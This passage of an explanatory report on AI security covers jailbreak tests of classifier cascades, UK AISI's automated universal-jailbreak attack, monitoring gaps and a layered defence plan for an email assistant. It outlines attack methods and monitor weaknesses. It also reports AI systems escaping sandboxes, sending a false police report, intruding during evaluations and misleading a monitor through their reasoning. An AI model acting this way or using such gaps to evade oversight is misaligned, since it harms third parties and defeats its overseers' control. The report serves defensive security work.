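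The conditions also changed between tests. For the two cascades, Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions, and showed red-teamers sample questions with the grading criteria. These changes probably helped the attackers, which makes the newer systems' results more impressive. But the last system protected a different model from the other three, and the attackers' skill may have varied.

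The final system had a refusal rate of 0.05%, about 40% higher than the 0.036% for the previous cascade, which had no probe. Part of the reason may be that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did in the offline study. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's rate with the 0.38% reported for the first published version, but their own implementation of the 2025 design had a rate of only 0.073%.

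That study also makes any combination of scores look a little better than it is, because the researchers chose the weights for each pair to minimise successful attacks on the same data that they used to report the results. The effect is probably small for the probe and the larger classifier, because equal weights worked almost as well. Red-teamers also tested the finished system with new attacks, so those results don't have this weakness.

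No participant in the bounty programme found an attack that got fully detailed answers to every question past the cascade of two classifiers. The most important caveat, given in a footnote, is that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The lack of a universal jailbreak in the final system's bounty test is therefore weak evidence that nobody can find one.

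### An automated attack from outside

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an outside test soon afterwards, on 17 February 2026. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* describes a fully automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the classifier that checks prompts to OpenAI's GPT-5. AISI does not specify the version of Anthropic's classifiers in its post, so the result may not apply to the system with the probe.

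UK AISI graded answers to harmful questions by the share of specific technical details they contained. Against Anthropic's classifiers, the attack raised the average score from 0% to 25.5%, and to 68% with some further prompting. It used about 660,000 queries and cost roughly $330. In the bounty test of Anthropic's final system, all the red-teamers combined made fewer than a third as many attempts. Against OpenAI's classifier, the average score reached 75.6% after 800,000 queries, which cost about $210.

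The low price understates how hard the attack is. UK AISI needed months to develop the method, and a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. Anthropic designed its classifiers mainly to stop less skilled attackers. The tests against OpenAI also used accounts that were exempt from bans. An ordinary customer who kept triggering the classifier would probably lose access.

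That exemption matters because it removed a layer. A classifier that judges one exchange at a time cannot detect that the same customer has been refused thousands of times, but a monitor that compares traffic across exchanges can. UK AISI recommends this kind of monitoring and warns that better classifiers alone may not be enough, because the attack is a general method rather than a single trick. Brown and colleagues' monitor for distributed attacks works similarly.

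Refusal training added little protection in this test. UK AISI got past the models' own refusals with a basic human-found jailbreak, and says such jailbreaks are much easier to develop than attacks on the classifiers. Judging the system by its number of layers would therefore have overstated its strength. Both companies have since developed measures against the attack.

Later tests of Claude Fable 5 were more favourable. Anthropic says that the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own staff together spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards before release without finding a universal jailbreak. The company's safety report describes breaking the cybersecurity safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

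### How the Gemini cascade differs

Google DeepMind's researchers combined a probe with a language model in another way. In the cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested for Gemini, the probe has two thresholds, and the language model reads only the prompts that score between them:

| Probe's score | Anthropic's system | Gemini cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Allow | Allow |
| Uncertain | Combine the probe's and the classifier's scores | The language model decides |
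| Very high | Combine the probe's and the classifier's scores | Flag immediately |

The Gemini design saves money on obvious attacks, but nothing corrects the probe when it flags a harmless prompt with high confidence. In Anthropic's system, a low enough score from the classifier can override the probe.

A cascade of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower combined error than either alone when Flash decided about 8% of cases. Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade can beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. Sending more prompts to Flash helps only up to a point, after which the error rises again because Flash's decisions replace the probe's in cases where the probe was more reliable. But the uncertainty is large, and most of the settings they compared have overlapping error bars. They also chose the thresholds for this comparison using the test data, though they doubt this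 matters much because there was so little to adjust.

The two monitors seem to have different weaknesses. On a set of publicly known jailbreaks, the probe missed 2.4% and Flash missed 8.7%. On harmful requests that another Gemini model rewrote as stories, the probe missed 42.5% and Flash only 20.7%. A cascade can use Flash's advantage on the stories only if the probe gives them uncertain scores. OpenAI's random sampling of unflagged traffic partly addresses this problem and would work equally well in the other two systems.

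Choosing a threshold requires an assumption about how common attacks are. Kramár and colleagues, for example, weight the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks. If 10 prompts in a million are attacks, one percentage point of false alarms is about 10,000 prompts and ten points of missed attacks is one attack, so a company using this weighting would accept about 10,000 false alarms to stop one more attack. If 1,000 prompts in a million are attacks, it would accept only about 100. A company that copies the weighting without knowing how common attacks are in its own traffic could end up with a very different trade-off from the one it wanted.

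### Turning detections into prevention

A monitor can also improve the layers in front of it. When someone finds an attack that works, the developer can collect examples, retrain a classifier on them and block the attack from then on.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a measured example from the dispute that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026. According to Anthropic, the government's order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new classifier on this behaviour and says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the order on 30 June, 18 days after issuing it. Anthropic adds that researchers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old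 and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong, but this is the company's account of their view.

The 99% applies to one known technique. It doesn't show how well the classifier handles variations on that technique or attacks that nobody has reported yet.

The new classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, though Anthropic doesn't say by how much. Even a small increase could block many more harmless requests than attacks. If 10 requests in a million used the technique and the new classifier wrongly flagged another 0.1% of harmless requests, it would refuse about 100 more harmless requests for every attack it stopped.

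It is also unclear whether the patch prevented any harm. Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who says she was the only outside expert to read the report, argues that no jailbreak took place. In Techzine's *'Fix this code'*, she calls the behaviour standard defensive work and warns that it is counterproductive to make models worse at finding bugs and checking repairs. Anthropic largely agrees about the behaviour. It found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration.

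Anthropic blocked the behaviour anyway because it deliberately refuses many requests that are probably harmless. With this safety margin, a minor jailbreak may unlock only something harmless. The approach makes sense if serious jailbreaks are much harder to find than minor ones, but the burden falls mostly on legitimate users.

Feedback can also shrink the margin. User-reported false alarms are as useful for retraining as missed attacks. Fable 5 launched with a very broad classifier for biology, and Anthropic then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution to add detailed exemptions for harmless uses, with advice from internal and external experts.

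Fast patching matters because some attackers need help for a long time. Anthropic expects that a non-expert trying to build a weapon would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months. It can often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days, while deeper flaws take weeks or months to fix. If a jailbreak stops working after ten days, the attacker has to find or obtain another, and the successful participants in the 2025 challenge needed about 50 hours each. Fast patching helps much less against someone who needs only a few answers, and Anthropic acknowledges that its protection is weaker there.

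None of this works unless the developer learns of the attack. Anthropic pays outsiders for reports of jailbreaks, hires companies to watch forums and black markets, and runs larger classifiers on past traffic, where speed matters less. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains that the company has also given government testers access to its systems at various stages of development to look for weaknesses before attackers do.

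Reports of jailbreaks can still go unanswered. In December 2026, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) relayed a security researcher's complaint that a jailbreak still worked and that the company didn't answer emails about its mistakes. The researcher and collaborators had described several ways around Claude's protections in July. This is one person's account, and outsiders often can't tell whether such a claim is serious. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covered an earlier claim that Anthropic said was not a real jailbreak.

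A common scale would make it easier to decide which jailbreak reports need an urgent response. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. The behaviour in the Amazon report would presumably score low on the first measure, since weaker models could do the same.

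Retraining can also make layers more alike. If a developer trains both the probe and the classifier on every newly discovered attack, both get better at catching those attacks but may share the same gaps. The developer can check for this by keeping some attacks out of all training and counting how many get past both. Cunningham and colleagues similarly limited their offline study to attacks from red-teamers whose work had never been used to train a classifier.

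## How should a security programme divide its effort?

Anthropic responded to the Amazon report within weeks by training a new classifier. It could do so because it controls the model, the classifier and the traffic. A company that rents a model for its email assistant controls none of these, so it has to work out which measures it can take before it sets priorities.

### What each organisation can see and change

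| | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Customer of a hosted model | Its prompts, the answers, the tool calls, and its own mail and network logs | Permissions, tools, filters around the model, choice of provider |
| Host of a model with public weights | All of this, plus the full chain of thought and the activations | Also probes, and the weights through further training |
| Developer | All of this, plus the training data and earlier versions of the model | Also the training data and the whole course of training |

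An organisation's access to a model and its training data also affects how it can respond when something goes wrong. When early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English questions in Russian, Anthropic found faulty examples in the training data. A company hosting an open-weights model with the same problem could only train the model further, which might not remove the fault, and a customer could only report the problem.

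OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require everyone who develops, runs, builds products on or uses a model to secure the systems they control. A European standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), already divides the work similarly between developers, who create or adapt a model, and system operators, who build it into their own infrastructure. A company that fine-tunes open weights for its own use is therefore probably both. Developers must tell operators about any threat they find but can't resolve, and operators must tell their users. Prompt injection is such a threat, so a customer can reasonably ask its provider how often injections still succeed.

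GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026) lists five safeguards that developers now use: filtering the data before training, further training afterwards, monitoring, access control, and evaluations before release. A customer cannot influence the first two but can run its own version of the other three. The paper does not list interpretability as a separate safeguard.

### Four threats and what helps against them

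| Threat | Prevention | Monitoring | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Refusal training and classifiers stop most attempts, but not every determined attacker | Comparing exchanges and accounts can expose repeated or divided attempts | Can suggest ways to harden the model |
| Prompt injection | Tight permissions limit what a successful injection can do | Judging the agent's actions catches many cases | Can show whether the hidden text caused the action, though a rerun without it is often enough |
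| Backdoor | Checking where the model and its data came from lowers the risk, and permissions limit the damage | Catches the harmful action, but only once someone uses the trigger | Might find the backdoor before anyone uses it, but no method does so reliably |
| Unauthorised action by the model | Sandboxes and permissions limit what the model can reach | Actions and written reasoning can reveal the problem early | Can help show whether the model misread its task or registered that it lacked permission |

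Limiting a model's permissions helps against three of the four threats, because a prompt injection, a backdoor or a model exceeding its task usually does damage through an action. In a jailbreak, the user wants the answer itself, so a sandbox doesn't help and the provider has to rely on refusals, classifiers and account monitoring.

### The case for prevention first

Tallam, who works for a security company, argues that security has to come before other efforts to make AI trustworthy, because an attacker can manipulate even a well-aligned model if the system around it is weak. Tallam also warns that openness about a model's workings can help attackers. But Tallam's broad idea of security includes continuous tracking of a system's inputs, "intermediate states" and outputs, so the argument supports internal monitoring too.

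A better argument for prevention is that an alert may come too late. Anthropic has disclosed that one of its models sent a false report to the Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026. According to Diario TI, the company discovered this 72 days later, on 28 September. Even an alert within a minute of the report being sent would not have stopped it.

A simple formula shows when this matters. Suppose prevention stops a share *b* of attacks, a monitor has recall *r*, and a response to its alert can still avert a share *s* of the harm. The share of the harm that remains is

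(1 − *b*)(1 − *rs*)

Let *b* be 90% and *r* be 80%. If the attack leaks a contract by email and the alert comes after the email has gone, *s* is 0 and 10% of the harm remains, the same as with no monitor. If the attack is an intrusion that takes several days, *s* might be 90%, and 0.1 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.9), or 2.8%, of the harm remains.

But if the monitor checks each email before releasing it, *s* is 1 for the leak as well, and only 2% of the harm remains. Some of the dispute is therefore about where to put the monitor rather than whether to have one.

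Prevention should come first when the harm is sudden and irreversible and the system's job is narrow enough for tight restrictions. For example, an assistant that files invoices needs few permissions, and a payment to a criminal is hard to recover.

### The case for monitoring first

The opposing argument is that *b* never reaches 100% and nobody knows its true value. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from sandboxes that the company had tested. ETSI warns that AI systems will remain at higher risk even after an organisation applies its controls.

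Monitoring also helps show which preventive measures are worth adopting. Diario TI reports that a Google DeepMind prototype reviewed about a million tasks by coding agents, and that most of the events it flagged came from misunderstandings or overeagerness rather than hostile intent. A company that found the same pattern in its own logs would do better to rewrite its agents' instructions and narrow their permissions than to buy another injection filter. The formula omits this benefit because it treats each attack separately.

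OpenAI's leaders have given monitoring an even larger role. InfoCom, a Greek technology outlet, reported in December 2026 that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing a limit, and the criteria for the first limit would focus on how well people can monitor the models. The company's reason is that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. It does not specify who would enforce the limits.

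A security programme should spend additional money on monitoring when an agent needs broad access to be useful, harm builds up over hours or days, and somebody can stop the agent. If nobody can stop it, a monitor mostly produces a record of what went wrong.

### The case for understanding first

A monitor can flag a failure that nobody has seen before, and a sandbox may contain it, but neither shows what caused it. The usual emergency measure is to go back to an earlier version of the model, but Megas and colleagues point out that the earlier version may have the same flaw, and that building and deploying a model without it can be hard. A developer in that position needs to know the cause to repair the system.

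Research on understanding models takes years, so it may need to start well before the models become more dangerous. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's account of its risks and concluded, according to Diario TI, that the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the safeguards. If that is right, the margin of safety will shrink as models improve. Altman and Brockman also argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can comprehend.

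OpenAI has started to put some of this into practice by signing agreements with four outside assessors in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's researchers will analyse models during training runs to help with debugging and alignment, while METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but notes that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

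The weakness of this argument is that a security programme can't yet rely on tools such as an auditor that explains a planted objective in at most 15% of attempts. Putting understanding first makes sense for a developer, which is often the first to see a new kind of failure and can retrain the model once it knows the cause. But the company with the email assistant would gain almost no security this year by spending money on interpretability research.

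### What official guidance asks for

Of the official documents, ETSI's standard has the clearest provision on internals. It states that operators and developers "should monitor internal states of their AI systems" where this could help them address security threats or make later analysis possible. In ETSI's vocabulary, "should" marks a recommendation and "shall" a requirement. The requirements include these:

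- Give the system only the permissions on other systems that it needs.
- Log what the system and its users do.
- Create, test and maintain plans for incidents and recovery.
- Run evaluations again on any released model before using it.

Even analysing the logs is recommended rather than required. The standard also doesn't define "internal states", so an operator could plausibly follow its recommendation about them without building a probe. Still, this is a formal European standard, adopted in December 2025, and national bodies had until 30 September 2026 to withdraw conflicting standards.

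NIST's catalogue of attacks by Vassilev and colleagues also describes mitigations, but it sets no requirements. NIST's draft cybersecurity profile for AI, now called the "Cyber SI Profile", is closer to a to-do list, though it is also voluntary and unfinished. In it, Megas and colleagues propose a priority for each item, from 1 (the highest) to 3. For securing AI systems, they give logging a 1, and they give a 2 to both limiting agents' network access and restricting their ability to run arbitrary code. The draft covers every kind of AI system, and this order would be odd for a programme that only ran agents.

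The draft's entry on logging calls for new kinds of records, such as the detection thresholds and other settings in use while the model runs. These would help an investigator work out why a monitor didn't raise an alert. The entry doesn't mention activations.

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI applies only to the most capable models. Developers sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter's examples of mitigations include monitoring and filtering a model's inputs and outputs. It also mentions transparent chains of thought as an emerging technique. Neither example requires reading the model's activations.

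Developers can do more than the law requires. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that fall under the AI Act, but the company keeps a separate Preparedness Framework for the most serious risks, partly because some of its practices exceed legal requirements.

### How OpenAI shifts its reliance from stage to stage

OpenAI's November 2026 account of its safeguards lists four layers: the model's alignment, sandboxing, safeguards that block actions, and monitoring. The company says it relies on a different mix of these layers during the research, internal use and public release stages of a model's life.

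During research, the main defence is containment. According to ITHome, a Chinese technology site, training environments for the most advanced models no longer have live internet access following the Hugging Face incident, and they are surrounded by several barriers, including sandboxes with restricted permissions, virtual machines and network boundaries. Strict containment is sensible at this stage because nobody yet knows how an experimental model will behave, and it can usually learn without the live internet.

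OpenAI doesn't rely on containment alone. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The documentation would cover investigations of past misalignment as well as technical and operational safeguards. OpenAI can also halt a model through a central system called Control Room, described in The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Every research task has an identifier, and the software that runs the model must get permission from Control Room before it produces more output. Control Room denies permission if a person or a monitor has stopped the task. The stop takes up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores earlier permissions.

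Internal use is harder to contain. Employees may give a model access to the wider internet, Slack, code and internal infrastructure, since it would be of little use to them otherwise. ITHome reports that OpenAI relies more on alignment, system-level safeguards and real-time monitoring at this stage. OpenAI watches particularly for attempts to get around security restrictions and for sensitive data leaving the company.

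After release, strangers also give the model instructions, and some of them are hostile. OpenAI describes the task at this stage as protecting against both misuse and misalignment at scale. The classifiers and account-level monitoring that help against jailbreaks then become important.

There is reason to take this order seriously, even though OpenAI is describing its own system, because it follows from how much access the model needs. The company removes access the model doesn't need and has to monitor how the model uses the access that makes it useful. The safeguards are expensive. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the extra computing during development at 20%. A small company can apply the same principle for much less than it would cost to copy the system.

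### Three numbers worth measuring

Google DeepMind proposes three measures for monitoring: coverage, detection and response time. Coverage is the share of activity that the monitor checks. A company can measure detection as recall at a fixed false positive rate, and response time as how long it takes to stop a problem after it starts.

These three work like links in a chain. Suppose a monitor checks 90% of the traffic and has a recall of 80%, but staff respond only during a 40-hour working week. A week has 168 hours, so if attacks are equally likely at any hour, staff are there for about 24% of them. The share of attacks that the monitor sees, flags and brings to somebody at once is

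0.9 × 0.8 × 0.24 ≈ 17%

Raising recall to 95% would increase this only to about 20%, while having someone on call at all hours would increase it to 72%. An alert raised on Saturday still has some value when someone reads it on Monday, but much less if the attack takes an hour.

All of these weaknesses have occurred in practice. According to Diario TI, METR and Redwood Research found that about 10% of the Codex traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unchecked between May and July 2026. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the faults they found, but at the end of October its alerts to staff outside frontier training still worked only in office hours, and its alerts for internal Codex traffic were off. Anthropic's unauthorised intrusions during cybersecurity evaluations happened in traffic of which it checked only a 0.2% sample.

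To measure recall, the company first decides how many false alarms its staff can handle. If the email assistant receives 5,000 harmless emails a day and staff can review ten false alarms a day, the false positive rate can be at most 0.2%. The company then sets the alarm threshold to meet that rate and measures recall on attacks planted by its red team. It shouldn't choose the threshold that maximises recall, because at realistic attack rates even a small rise in the false positive rate adds far more false alarms than there are genuine ones.

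The company should also test how the monitor performs when it is given different information. In one incident with Claude Mythos 5, METR found that a monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the chain of thought, and about 50% when it couldn't. The monitor had probably accepted the model's written justifications. One incident isn't enough to show that monitors should ignore reasoning, but it is a good reason to run both versions on the same test and keep whichever combination catches more.

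A company should measure response time from the harmful action to the moment someone stops the system. If it starts measuring when an employee opens the alert, it will leave out the longest delays.

### Who answers an alert

A specific person has to receive the alert and have the authority to act on it. A junior analyst who needs a director's permission to switch off the assistant at night will usually wait until morning. It is better to agree in advance that anyone on duty may suspend the assistant's ability to send, and that nobody will blame them if the alarm was false.

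Some responses don't need a person. OpenAI's monitor can trigger a stop through Control Room, and if Control Room fails, all requests to the models concerned stop until it works again. A total shutdown would be excessive for an email assistant, which could keep drafting messages but lose the ability to send them when its monitor fails.

### The privacy cost of logs

An email assistant's logs duplicate the company's correspondence. Megas and colleagues advise treating a model as being as sensitive as the data it can access, and the same should apply to its logs. ETSI requires operators to tell users how the system uses and stores their data, including whether employees may review it. But a customer's supplier who emails the assistant has usually not agreed to any such use of their data.

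Storing activations makes this worse and takes far more space than storing text. The activations for a single token need about 377 kilobytes, assuming 46 layers of 4,096 numbers at two bytes each. An email of 1,000 tokens would need 377 megabytes, and 5,000 such emails a day would need about 1.9 terabytes, compared with perhaps 20 megabytes for their text. Activations also contain information about the text, so the company can't treat them as anonymous. It makes more sense to store the probe's score and recompute the activations from saved text for the few cases that need investigation.

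The company could keep tool calls, recipients and scores for a year, because they reveal less than full messages and are often enough to notice a pattern. It could delete the full text after a month unless an alert refers to it, but then it would have no full text to examine if it discovered an intrusion after 72 days. For tests that need realistic material, the company could strip identifying details from old emails, as OpenAI does with real conversations before having models continue them.

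### The email assistant on a hosted model

Suppose the company rents its model. The assistant reads outside email, searches internal files and can send messages. It would be hard to justify starting with anything other than permissions:

1. *Cut the assistant's permissions.* It should search only the files that its current user may read, lose that access while it processes a stranger's email, and need a person's approval to write to new addresses. This comes first because it limits the damage however the attacker words the email, and a predictable program enforces it.
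2. *Keep logs where the assistant can't change them.* The logs should cover incoming emails, tool calls and outgoing messages. Without them, the company can't measure coverage, investigate an incident or build the later measures.
3. *Name the people who respond, and give them a switch.* This costs little and takes an afternoon to rehearse. It comes before the monitor because an alert that nobody answers is useless.
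4. *Add a monitor that judges actions.* It should read the whole conversation and hold any message that contains a contract or goes to an unusual recipient. The remaining messages can go out at once and wait for a later check.
5. *Test everything with planted attacks, and repeat the tests whenever the provider changes the model.* This is also how the company finds out the monitor's recall.

Tests are fifth on the list because they are most useful once there is a system to test, but the company should do a first round before launch. A filter on incoming email is worth switching on if the provider supplies one, but it isn't on the list because adaptive attackers have beaten so many such filters. If the assistant's tasks are predictable, a design like CaMeL could replace much of the first measure.

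The company can't read activations here, so it has to address internal monitoring in its contract with the provider. It can ask whether the provider runs probes, whether the provider will pass on alerts about the company's account, and how long the provider keeps the company's data.

### The same assistant on open weights

If the company downloads a model and runs it on its own servers, it gains access to the activations but loses the provider's classifiers, its account monitoring and its security team. The order changes accordingly:

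1. *Check where the model came from.* The company should download it from a trusted source, verify its signature or cryptographic hash, fix the version, and run its own evaluations. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Is Getting Smarter. Is Your Supply Chain Keeping Up?* recalls a case from 2023 in which researchers uploaded an altered copy of a popular open model to a public site. It passed normal tests and misbehaved only on particular prompts.
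2. *Restrict permissions, and isolate the server.* The reasons are the same as before, and the server that runs the model should also have no route to the internet except through the mail system.
3. *Set up logs, a switch and someone to answer.* The company can now stop the model itself, without depending on a provider.
4. *Run a separate monitor on actions.* No provider is watching in the background, so this monitor has to cover everything.
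5. *Build a probe on the company's own email.* The training examples should include harmless messages that look suspicious, such as a colleague's forwarded instructions, and the company should rebuild the probe after every change to the model.

The first measure takes less than a day and has to happen before installation. A matching hash proves that the file is the one the developer published, but it does not rule out a backdoor planted by poisoned data during training. Restricted permissions therefore come next.

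The probe is last because it needs labelled examples, which the logs and planted attacks will supply. At 5,000 emails a day, it also saves little money, since a language model could read them all. Its main value would be catching attacks that the text monitor misses, and the company should check that it does so before relying on it. At five million emails a day, the probe might move up to fourth, because having a language model read every message would be expensive.

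With access to the weights, the company could also train the model to resist injections, for example with Activation Consistency Training. However, this method worked much less well against injections than against jailbreaks. A small team would probably get more from spending that time on permissions.
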